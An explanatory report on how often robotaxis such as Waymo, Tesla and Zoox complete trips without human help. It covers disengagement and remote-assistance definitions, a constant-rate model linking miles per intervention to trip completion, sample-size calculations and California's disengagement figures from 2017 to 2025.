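# When robotaxis will complete nearly all trips without human help: forecasts and the disengagement record

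## What counts as a trip completed without human help

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software drives, with or without a company employee on board. Passengers hail one through an app. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American operator. Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, run smaller services in the United States, and Baidu is the best known of several operators in China.

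In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, to ask about the workers who assist their vehicles remotely. His office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven employ such workers and that all seven refused to disclose how often they step in. A forecast that more than 95 percent of trips will need no human help therefore has no fixed meaning until the forecaster says which help and which trips count.

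Engineers describe how a person and software share the work of driving with a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2 the software steers and sets the speed, but a human must watch the road all the time. Tesla sells private owners a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). At Level 4 the software does all the driving within certain limits, and if something goes wrong it has to bring the car to a safe stop without waiting for anyone. Those limits, called the system's operating domain, are the places, roads, weather and hours for which engineers designed it.

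The level describes the software's design, not whether anyone sits in the driver's seat. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treats a car as an autonomous test vehicle whether or not a person rides along to monitor it, under the definitions in its *Order to Adopt*. So a company may run Level 4 software with a safety driver, an employee in the car who can take over at any moment. The service becomes driverless only when no employee is in the car. People elsewhere may still help, so a driverless trip is not necessarily one completed without human help.

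### One ride, five ways to need a person

The average Waymo ride in California in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.25 miles, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Halfway through a ride of that length, a removal van might block the lane, and the car could get past only by crossing the centre line.

If the car has a safety driver, she may take the wheel, steer around the van and switch the software back on. The passenger arrives a minute late and may not have noticed.

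In a driverless car, the software may instead stop and send a question to a support centre. A worker there looks at the camera images and confirms that the car may cross the line. This is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice or confirmation while the software keeps driving. The California DMV's definition allows the remote assistant to give the car information or new goals so that the trip can continue, but not to drive it. Waymo's staff answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the software can use or reject their suggestions, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

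Some companies also let remote workers steer, brake or accelerate the car. This is remote driving, which California's rules define separately. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says its assistants do not drive, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company also said its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle.

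If none of this works, perhaps because a sensor has failed or the connection has dropped, the company sends a technician to move, fix or tow the car, which is called a field retrieval. California's new regulations use a related but narrower term, "vehicle immobilization", for when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot go on until somebody retrieves it or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that breaks down in a parking bay would need a field retrieval but would not count as an immobilization.

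A passenger may lose patience, get out and walk before reaching the destination. If no employee intervened, a log of human interventions would have no entry for that trip, even though the car did not complete it.

The table shows how these outcomes score under five measures. In the retrieval case, we assume the technician drives the passenger the rest of the way in the same car.

| What happened | Disengagement? | Completed without field retrieval? | Completed without a person driving? | Completed without any human help? | Request fulfilled? |
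|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver steers around the van | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Remote worker confirms the manoeuvre | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remote worker drives the car past | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Technician comes and drives | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Passenger leaves early | No | No | No | No | No |

A company that ran only these five rides in a day could correctly report that it fulfilled 80 percent of requests. It could also correctly report a completion rate of 60 percent, 20 percent or zero, depending on which kinds of help it chose to exclude.

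### Disengagements, assistance and fulfilment

A disengagement occurs when self-driving mode ends during a drive because the system failed or a person took over. For years, California required companies testing on its roads to report their disengagements, but it dropped the requirement in 2026. The legal definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases where the technology failed or where safety required someone to switch it off. The test driver, a remote operator, a passenger or the technology itself could initiate a disengagement.

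Remote assistance leaves self-driving mode on, so it normally produces no disengagement. A fleet could receive remote advice on every ride and still report zero disengagements. Overlooking this is the most common way to misread the older figures. Disengagement counts suit the period when safety drivers are on board, because the drivers deal with most trouble by taking the wheel. Once they leave, much of the same trouble leads to questions for the support centre, and counts of remote assistance become the better measure. A fall in disengagements at that point may mean that the software has improved, or only that remote staff are giving the help that safety drivers used to give.

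The companies say their software drives safely without advice from remote workers and would ignore a dangerous suggestion. Markey's office cites a case, investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that advice can decide what the car does, so a strict count of unaided trips has to exclude rides with remote assistance. A looser count, of trips on which no human drove, can reasonably include them.

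Disengagements also differ in severity. A critical disengagement is one that the person reporting it judged necessary for safety. The FSD Community Tracker, where Tesla owners pool logs of their own drives, counts a disengagement as critical if it avoids an accident or stops the car from running a red light. Disengaging because the car is in the wrong lane, or as a courtesy to another driver, is non-critical. The tracker counts a light tap on the accelerator as an "intervention" rather than a disengagement. Drivers make these judgments about their own drives, so a nervous driver and a relaxed one could log the same trip differently.

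Miles per disengagement is the number of miles driven in self-driving mode divided by the number of disengagements. A car that covers 10,000 miles with four disengagements scores 2,500. The figure doesn't account for trip length, so two fleets with the same score will complete different shares of their trips without a disengagement if one makes short trips downtown and the other makes long ones to the airport.

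The trip completion rate is the share of started trips that reach their destination without a specified kind of human help. A rate published without naming that kind of help could be any of the three in the table.

The fulfilment rate is the share of ride requests that end in a completed ride, whether or not a person helped the car. Waymo fulfilled 95.5 percent of about 3.9 million requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Roughly 175,000 requests did not end in a ride, but a request can fail because no car was free or because the customer cancelled, and neither has anything to do with the software's skill. A service with too few cars might turn away half its customers and complete every remaining trip without human help. Its fulfilment rate would be 50 percent, while its rate of trips completed without help would be 100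 percent.

The companies file the underlying figures each quarter with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's regulator of passenger services. In February 2026, Zoox corrected its filing for the second quarter of 2025 after finding errors that affected its trip fulfilment data, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The same page defines a "stoppage event" as a car that has stopped and is not moving when it should be. Operators must report these events, which are more closely related to human help than trip fulfilment is.

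### Which trips go into the denominator

Counting human help per mile or per ride can give different results even when the cars perform exactly as before. According to Hubbard's figures for California, Waymo logged 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which its remote team helped a car. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. But the fleet drove 18 percent more miles while rides fell by 3 percent, because many more cars were driving around empty. As a result, the rate per ride rose by a fifth, from about 3.3 to about 4 stops per 100 rides.

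The same figures give a rough lower bound on the share of rides without a stop. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the quarter, so even if every stop had happened on a different ride, about 96 percent of rides would have had none. The real share is probably higher, since nearly half the miles had no passenger aboard and some stops must have happened on those miles. But the share of rides without any help would be lower if cars also took advice without stopping and the count leaves that out. Waymo already appears to complete more than 95 percent of started rides in one state without a remote-assistance stop.

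Those rides all took place inside Waymo's operating domain, which the company defines. It halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. During such a pause, a trip that needs a freeway either takes slower streets or never starts, and trips that never start cannot lower the completion rate. An operator can therefore raise its rate by declining hard trips, and expanding into difficult territory can lower the rate even if the software has not got worse. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Completion rates from before and after that expansion cover different sets of trips.

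A far larger denominator is all the trips people take anywhere, by any means. The share of these that robotaxis complete unaided is a product of three terms:

share of all trips = *c* × *a* × *p*

Here *c* is the share of all trips that fall inside some robotaxi's operating domain, *a* is the share of those that a robotaxi carries, and *p* is the trip completion rate. If, for illustration, a tenth of all trips fall inside a domain, robotaxis carry a twentieth of those, and 99 percent of the trips they carry are completed without help, the product is about 0.5 percent. Raising *p* to 100 percent would barely change it. For the product to exceed 95 percent, each term would have to exceed 95 percent, and *a* depends on prices, habits and the number of cars built. A forecast about all trips is therefore mostly about where robotaxis will operate and how much of the market they will win. Records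 of disengagements and remote help are mainly useful for forecasting reliability, which is the question when a forecast covers only the trips that a service accepts.

### Driverless services at the end of 2026

Waymo is well ahead in the United States. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts its new total at 14 cities, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) puts it at 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city, but Herger reproduces Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, down to a few dozen in the newest markets. The lower bounds for the ten largest fleets add up to 3,600. In February, Waymo reported a total of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. By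 September, California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week. Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and has announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore.

Tesla has grown quickly from a much smaller base. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) reported that on November 2 Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla runs robotaxis with no employee in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* also lists San Antonio as of November 19. Tesla carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area too, but drivers supervise those robotaxis, so they are not driverless.

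That mixture makes Tesla's totals hard to interpret. In September the company claimed one million "unsupervised" miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. In early December it claimed ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving. Rapid growth or a wider definition could explain the jump. A crowd-sourced count put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. For one week in October, Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, though Waymo's weekly total across the country was still seven times as large, Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

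People also have fewer ways to help some of Tesla's newer cars. The Cybercab, in service in Austin and Dallas, has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could not take over. A technician who reaches a stranded Cybercab also cannot get in and drive it away by hand.

In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo was the only company reporting to the CPUC under California's full deployment programme, while Zoox was still reporting under the pilot programme. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless services in China, but the Californian filings, which give quarterly counts of requests, stops and remote help for Waymo, do not cover their rides there.

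## How miles between interventions translate into completed trips

Test reports and drivers' logs usually give miles per disengagement, while forecasts about robotaxis usually concern the share of trips completed without human help. Converting one into the other requires a trip length and an assumption about how interventions are distributed over the miles. The arithmetic is the same for every kind of human help, so "intervention" here can mean any kind, as long as one definition applies throughout the count.

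### The constant-rate model

Suppose a car needs one intervention per *M* miles on average, and every mile carries the same risk, whatever happened on the miles before it. The chance of getting through a single mile without help is then about 1 − 1/*M*. To finish a trip of *L* miles without help, the car has to get through all of them, so we multiply that chance by itself *L* times. When *M* is large, the result is almost exactly

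*P* = exp(−*L*/*M*)

where *P* is the share of trips completed without an intervention and exp is the exponential function. Rearranging gives the miles per intervention that a target share requires:

*M* = *L* / (−ln *P*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 5-mile trip and a target of 95 percent, −ln 0.95 is 0.0513, so the required distance between interventions is 5 divided by 0.0513, or about 97 miles. The table repeats the calculation for other targets and for a 15-mile trip. Its last column applies each target to a fleet giving 400,000 rides a week, the figure Waymo reported in February 2026.

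| Trips completed without an intervention | Miles per intervention, 5-mile trips | Miles per intervention, 15-mile trips | Rides a week needing a person, out of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47 | 142 | 40,000 |
| 95% | 97 | 292 | 20,000 |
| 99% | about 500 | about 1,500 | 4,000 |
| 99.9% | about 5,000 | about 15,000 | 400 |
| 99.99% | about 50,000 | about 150,000 | 40 |

If trips are three times as long, a robotaxi must average three times as many miles between interventions to complete the same share of them without help. From 99 percent upwards, each extra nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, requires about ten times as many miles between interventions. In this range, the share of trips needing help is roughly the trip length *L* divided by the miles per intervention *M*, so at one intervention per 500 miles, about 1 percent of 5-mile trips need help.

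A car will usually need help before it has driven *M*, its average distance between interventions. A car that averages 100 miles per intervention would finish only 37 percent of 100-mile drives without one, and half of 69-mile drives. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, made this conversion for Tesla's supervised system in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It multiplied the average distance between disengagements in Tesla owners' logs by ln 2, about 0.69, to find the length of drive that the system has an even chance of completing.

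*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same model, which also describes radioactive decay, to AI systems doing software tasks. Ord's rule for converting between success rates is that the length achievable at rate *p* is ln *p* / ln *q* times the length achievable at rate *q*. Long drives are therefore weak evidence of reliability on short ones. A car with an even chance of completing a 100-mile drive would have a 90 percent chance of completing about 15 miles and a 99 percent chance of completing only about a mile and a half.

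The formula can be applied to Waymo's remote-assistance stops in California, which occurred once every 204 miles in the third quarter. At that rate, about 98 percent of rides of the average length, 4.25 miles, would finish without a stop, assuming that stops are as common per mile with a passenger aboard as without. The rough lower bound of 96 percent was smaller because it also counted stops by empty cars. To reach 99 percent, Waymo would need to reduce stops to one every 423 miles, about half the present frequency.

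### A low bar with a driver on board, a poor one without

Completing 95 percent of trips without help is an undemanding standard for a car with a safety driver on board. At 25 miles per hour, a car that needs help every 97 miles needs it about once in four hours. The driver can easily manage that, since each intervention may take her a few seconds and the company already pays her for the whole shift.

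For a driverless fleet giving 400,000 rides a week, the same 95 percent completion rate leaves 20,000 rides needing human help, an average of about two a minute. The burden depends on the kind of help needed. If each case took a remote worker one minute, the work would take about 333 hours a week, which eight or nine full-time employees could handle if requests arrived evenly. If each case took a technician an hour in the field, the company would need about 500 technicians working 40-hour weeks, and 20,000 passengers would be stranded each week. At 99.99 percent, one technician could handle the week's 40 retrievals. These durations are illustrative, but they show why a 95 percent completion rate could be tolerable if the remaining rides needed only remote advice, but ruinous if they needed field retrieval.

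The human workload may also fall more slowly than the number of interventions. METR warned in January 2026 that when an AI system doing software work needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and each will take more human labour. Something similar could happen with cars if engineers fix the simple problems first and leave those that confuse even remote workers.

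### When interventions cluster on hard routes

Some streets are riskier than others, but the model treats every mile as equally risky. A car may drive for weeks without trouble and then need help three times at one set of roadworks.

A hypothetical fleet with two 5-mile routes, one easy and one hard, shows how this affects the trip count. All interventions happen on the hard route. In every row below, the fleet averages one intervention per 100 miles, and only the concentration of interventions changes.

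| Share of trips on the hard route | Interventions on the hard route | All trips completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | One per 100 miles | 95.1% |
| 1 in 2 | One per 50 miles | 95.2% |
| 1 in 10 | One per 10 miles | 96.1% |
| 1 in 100 | One per mile | 99.0% |

More trips finish without help than the formula predicts because a trip that needs help five times still counts as only one failed trip. The difference is small when the hard route is moderately hard and large when the car nearly always needs help on it. In the bottom row, the fleet completes 99 percent of its trips without help at a fifth of the miles per intervention that the formula gives for that rate.

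Clustering can only raise the share of trips completed without an intervention. By the same reasoning as Waymo's lower bound, five interventions per 100 trips leave at least 95 trips without one. A fleet may therefore complete 95 percent of 5-mile trips without help before it reaches 97 miles per intervention.

It also means that miles per intervention can rise greatly with little effect on the share of trips completed. If the operator in the bottom row fixed its software for the one hard route, or stopped serving it, interventions would fall to zero and miles per intervention would grow without limit, but the completion rate would rise only from 99 to 100 percent.

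Mixed routes also change how reliability falls with distance. Ord points out in a footnote that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly with length than an exponential curve, even when each task has a constant failure rate. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord has since concluded that the failure rate of AI agents declines as they work through a task. Zhao showed that the curves behind this conclusion can't establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Likewise, a high completion rate on long robotaxi trips would not show that a car gets more reliable as a journey goes on, because the long trips might use easier roads.

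According to Zhao's analysis, repeating the same tasks can separate the explanations. If every task has the same 95 percent chance of success, two attempts at one task will both succeed about 90 percent of the time. If instead 95 percent of tasks always work and the rest never do, both attempts will succeed 95 percent of the time. A robotaxi fleet could complete 95 percent of its trips without help in either case, but the effect on commuters would differ. In the first case, someone taking ten rides a week has a 60 percent chance of a week without an intervention. In the second, 19 commuters in 20 never need help and the twentieth needs it on every ride.

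### When the mix of trips changes

A company that expands its service changes both *L* and *M*. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), analysed 13.8 million Waymo trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried passengers for about 54 percent of their miles, or an average of 3.4 miles per ride. Rides have lengthened since the middle of 2025, which he attributes to suburban expansion and freeway service. By the third quarter of 2026 the average was 4.25 miles, about a quarter longer. If the risk per mile had stayed the same, the share of rides needing help would also have risen by about a quarter.

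The risk of intervention per mile probably differs between freeways and city streets. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's defence laboratory on safety arguments, note that cars driven mainly on controlled-access highways are likely to have fewer disengagements than cars on crowded urban streets. If a fleet moves to easier roads, the drop in disengagements can therefore be mistaken for an improvement in its software.

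Suppose a fleet makes only 5-mile city trips and needs an intervention every 100 miles on average. It completes 95.1 percent of trips without one. The company then starts driving on freeways, and a fifth of its trips are now 20-mile freeway trips that need an intervention only every 1,000 miles. Miles per intervention for the whole fleet rise from 100 to about 182, although the software is no better on any road. The share of trips completed without help, which is what matters for a forecast about trips, rises only from 95.1 to 95.7 percent.

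Drivers' behavior can also affect the figures. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that safety drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if the system hasn't changed. METR similarly worries that the owners in its Tesla calculation may switch the system on only in conditions they know it can handle. In that case *M* describes the drives owners chose to give the software, and a robotaxi that has to accept any trip within its operating domain would probably do worse.

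Applying a rate from short trips to long ones also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same part done alone. In four experiments with two language models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the shorter and longer tasks shared. For cars, the 15-mile column in the first table also holds only if the roads are similar, and a 15-mile airport run seldom uses the same kinds of roads as three downtown trips.

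### When many cars fail together

A yearly average can hide the days when a fleet needs the most human help. If 99.9 percent of trips were completed without it, a service giving 400,000 rides a week would have about 57 rides a day that need help. If the failures were independent, the daily number would seldom exceed 80, and the company could plan its staffing around that.

Failures can affect many cars at once, because every car runs the same software and the cars share mobile networks, maps and weather. Waymo (2026) told the state's regulator that during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area within eleven hours. Such a day barely changes the annual completion rate, but requests for help pile up that day, and a company with only enough staff for an average day will leave cars waiting.

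A run of good trips is also weaker evidence when the same conditions affect all of them. A thousand rides without human help during one dry week in Phoenix are in some respects a single test of how the software handles dry weather there.

### How many trips a claim needs

If a car finishes every trip in a test without help, how many trips does it take to support a claim about its completion rate? Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, use a standard formula for tests without failures:

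*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Here *R* is the claimed reliability, *C* is the desired confidence and *n* is the number of failure-free trials. They apply the formula to miles, but it works equally well for trips. When *R* and *C* are both 95 percent, *n* is 58.4, so the test takes 59 trips. A car whose true completion rate was 95 percent or lower would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing 59 trips in a row.

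| Completion rate claimed | Clean trips needed (95% confidence) | One car making 20 trips a day | A fleet giving 400,000 rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 3 days | 1.5 minutes |
| 99% | 299 | 15 days | 7.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 5 months | 75 minutes |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 4 years | 13 hours |

The number of trips without a failure needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate of one failure in 1,000 trips takes about 3,000 trips without a failure.

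Showing that a car completes at least 95 percent of its trips without help takes 59 trips if there are no interventions, 93 if there is one, and 124 if there are two. A car that barely meets that standard will usually need help at least once in 59 trips. If its true completion rate is 96 percent, it has a 9 percent chance of completing all 59 without help, and even a car with a 99 percent rate has only a 55 percent chance. An intervention during a short trial is therefore poor evidence that a car falls below 95 percent. A clean trial of 20 trips is also poor evidence that a car exceeds 95 percent, because one that needed help on one trip in ten would complete 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time.

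All these numbers assume that the test trips are representative of the trips the claim covers. METR, discussing how to measure 99 percent reliability in AI systems, also arrives at roughly 300 tasks but stresses that they must be highly diverse, or the sample may miss the kind of task the system fails at. A robotaxi sample therefore needs to include nights, rain, school runs and stadium crowds in their usual proportions. A large operator collects enough trips for a 99.9 percent claim in little more than an hour, but trips from a single hour can't cover every season.

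Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the software must also stay the same throughout the test. If the system relies on machine learning, they think confidence in one version probably can't be carried over to the next, because engineers can't explain precisely what an update has changed. A fleet can retest a new version quickly. A private owner who makes two trips a day needs about a month for the 59-trip test and four years for the 2,995-trip one, by which time the original software may have been replaced.

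### Why safety claims need far more driving

Kalra and Paddock studied deaths, which are far rarer than interventions. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, or one per 92 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher death rate than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

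The formula that gives 59 trips also shows that a 99.9 percent claim requires 2,995 trips without an intervention, or about 15,000 miles at 5 miles a trip. Testing for deaths with the same formula requires about 18,000 times as many miles because deaths are much rarer than interventions.

That is also the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take more than 11 billion miles. Reported crashes are more common than deaths, so showing the same improvement in them would take fewer miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculate as 65 million.

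When they wrote, Google's entire fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode. They concluded that no company could prove its cars were safe by test-driving them before release. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026. Hubbard put Waymo's third-quarter total in California alone at 33.3 million miles. At that pace, Waymo would cover 65 million miles in about six months and 275 million in about two years, but 8.8 billion would still take 66 years.

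The RAND test's threshold of 275 million miles applies only to driving without a death, so passing that mileage isn't enough to meet it. Waymo's total also spans years of changing software. The human benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, while Waymo's cars drive only within their operating domain. A fair comparison would need the human death rate on the same roads, which would change the number of miles required.

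Other evidence can reduce the driving needed. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method that starts with the confidence engineers already have, for instance from tests of individual components, and updates it with the road results. If that initial confidence is strong, the required mileage can become feasible. The engineers must then justify their initial confidence, and a high completion rate does not justify it, because a car can run a red light and still complete its trip if it hits no one and nobody intervenes.

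## California's disengagement reports and their numbers

From 2014 to 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to tell the state's DMV how often the cars dropped out of self-driving mode. Most published figures for miles per disengagement come from these reports. The only human help the reports count is a safety driver taking over when the technology fails or safety requires it. They omit remote assistance and the commercial driverless service that accounts for most of Waymo's driving in the state.

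### What companies had to file

The original rule, reprinted by Autoblog (2014), applied to every company with a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. A company had to keep records from the day it received its permit and file a report by January 1 each year for the twelve months to November 30, so the "2025" figures run from December 2024 to November 2025. Companies had to report the number of disengagements in each month, the type of road and the circumstances, such as rain, roadworks or a planned test of the technology. They also had to report the miles each car had driven in self-driving mode and how long drivers took to take control after the car alerted them to a failure.

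By 2024 the reports no longer included reaction times. The later text in the California Code of Regulations instead required companies to state whether a driver was on board, whether the car could operate without one, and who or what had ended self-driving mode. Companies gave the type of road for every disengagement but reported miles only by car and by month, so readers could not calculate a company's miles per disengagement on freeways.

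Companies did not have to report simulations, driving on private roads or in other states, or tests of systems below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Tesla's Level 2 system therefore never appeared in the figures. Companies also did not have to report disengagements when driving under a deployment permit, which California issues separately for commercial service.

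That exemption came to cover most of the driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Its last disengagement report covered 3.3 million test miles. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reporting to commercial service from July 2025, but in February 2026 the DMV still described deployment as exempt.

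### The figures from 2017 to 2025

The last column of the table applies the exponential model to a 5-mile trip.

| Company | Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 5-mile trips without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2017 | 352,000 | about 63 | 5,595 | 99.91% |
| Waymo | 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 | 99.95% |
| Waymo | 2019 | over 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 | 99.96% |
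| Waymo | 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 99.98% |
| Waymo | 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 | 99.94% |
| Waymo | 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 | 99.97% |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 99.97% |
| Cruise | 2018 | 447,621 | 86 | 5,205 | 99.90% |
| Cruise | 2020 | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 | 99.98% |
| Cruise | 2022 | 863,000 | 9 | about 96,000 | 99.99% |
| Zoox | 2020 | 102,521 | 63 | 1,627 | 99.69% |
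| Zoox | 2023 | 710,409 | 4 | 177,602 | 99.997% |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 99.992% |
| Nuro | 2019 | 68,762 | 34 | 2,022 | 99.75% |
| Nuro | 2020 | 55,370 | 11 | 5,034 | 99.90% |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 99.76% |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 99.23% |

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company, and Nuro is developing robotaxis with Uber. Waymo published its own disengagement rates for 2017 and 2018, and The Robot Report gave Cruise's for 2018. The 2020 figures come from *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021), which compiled DMV data for 29 companies. The 2023 figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published the DMV data for 2025 in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Some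 published figures differ slightly. For instance, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses Waymo's 2018 report to calculate 11,154 miles per disengagement, about 1 percent more than Waymo's own number.

The 2025 miles in the table were almost certainly driven with a safety driver on board. According to the Assembly's paper, 4.192 million of that year's roughly 9 million test miles were driverless. That leaves about 4.8 million, close to the three companies' total of 4.7 million in the table.

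Cruise's disengagement rate fell from more than 500 per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to fewer than 3 in September 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Its average for the 2016 reporting year was about 18, or one every 55 miles, and for 2017 it was 0.8, as Claims Journal (2018) reported, or one every 1,214 miles, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The best company in the 2016 reports already averaged about 5,100 miles per disengagement, based on the rate in Bloomfield and colleagues' *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

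At one disengagement every 55 miles, about 91 percent of 5-mile trips would finish without one. At one every 1,214 miles, the share is 99.6 percent. Cruise therefore passed 95 percent between its 2016 and 2017 reports, and every row of the table gives a share above 99 percent. By these reports alone, a forecast that more than 95 percent of trips would need no human help had come true for the leading companies by 2017, three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

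This is because the reports count so few of the ways a person can help. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) defines a disengagement as any event that ends self-driving mode, and notes in a footnote that California's term covers only certain safety-relevant ones. If a safety driver took the wheel to get around a parked van, with nobody in danger and nothing broken, the official count might not include it. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on the share of trips in which nobody took over. They also leave out remote help. Waymo's cars recently had one remote-assistance stop every 204 miles, about 94 times as often as its test cars had reportable disengagements in 2025.

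### How much twenty events can tell

Zoox's 2025 figure of 60,682 miles per disengagement is based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected count over the same distance is about 12 to 31, or roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. For 5-mile trips, that means a completion rate between 99.987 and 99.995 percent. The uncertainty is therefore irrelevant to a 95 percent forecast, though it matters a good deal for ranking companies or drawing a trend line.

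The same calculation gives a range of about 16,600 to 22,400 miles for Waymo and 570 to 735 miles for Nuro. The three ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between the companies, but differences in roads, cars and reporting habits could.

Zoox's disengagement rate probably got worse between 2023 and 2025, but the 2023 data are too sparse to show by how much. Its 2023 figure for miles per disengagement was three times as high as its 2025 figure, but it comes from only four disengagements, which are compatible with a true figure anywhere from 69,000 to 650,000 miles. If the true rate had been the same in both years, four or fewer of the two years' 24 disengagements would fall within the 2023 miles only about 3 percent of the time. Consumer Watchdog says that both Zoox and Waymo improved between 2024 and 2025, so Zoox's 2024 figure must have been even lower than its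 2025 figure.

### Why Waymo's rate fell while its service grew

Waymo's miles per disengagement peaked in 2020, then fell by almost three-quarters. The figure recovered to about 17,000 in 2022 and was still only 19,234 in 2025. Waymo's driverless service grew rapidly over the same years, from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco, and from 140,000 in 2023 to 5 million in 2024 in Los Angeles, according to company figures cited by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

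Part of the 2020 peak may be due to chance, because Waymo reported only 21 disengagements that year, when the pandemic cut its test miles by more than half. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19,600 to 48,400 miles per disengagement, and its lower end is close to the 2025 figure. But chance can't explain the increase to 292 disengagements in 2021.

Hawkins reports in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* that Waymo attributed that increase to a new vehicle. In *Inside Autonomous Vehicles*, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx suggested instead that the increase came from Waymo moving much more of its testing into San Francisco, where dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians made driving harder. He called this speculation. Both explanations may be right, and a company-wide total doesn't show how much each contributed.

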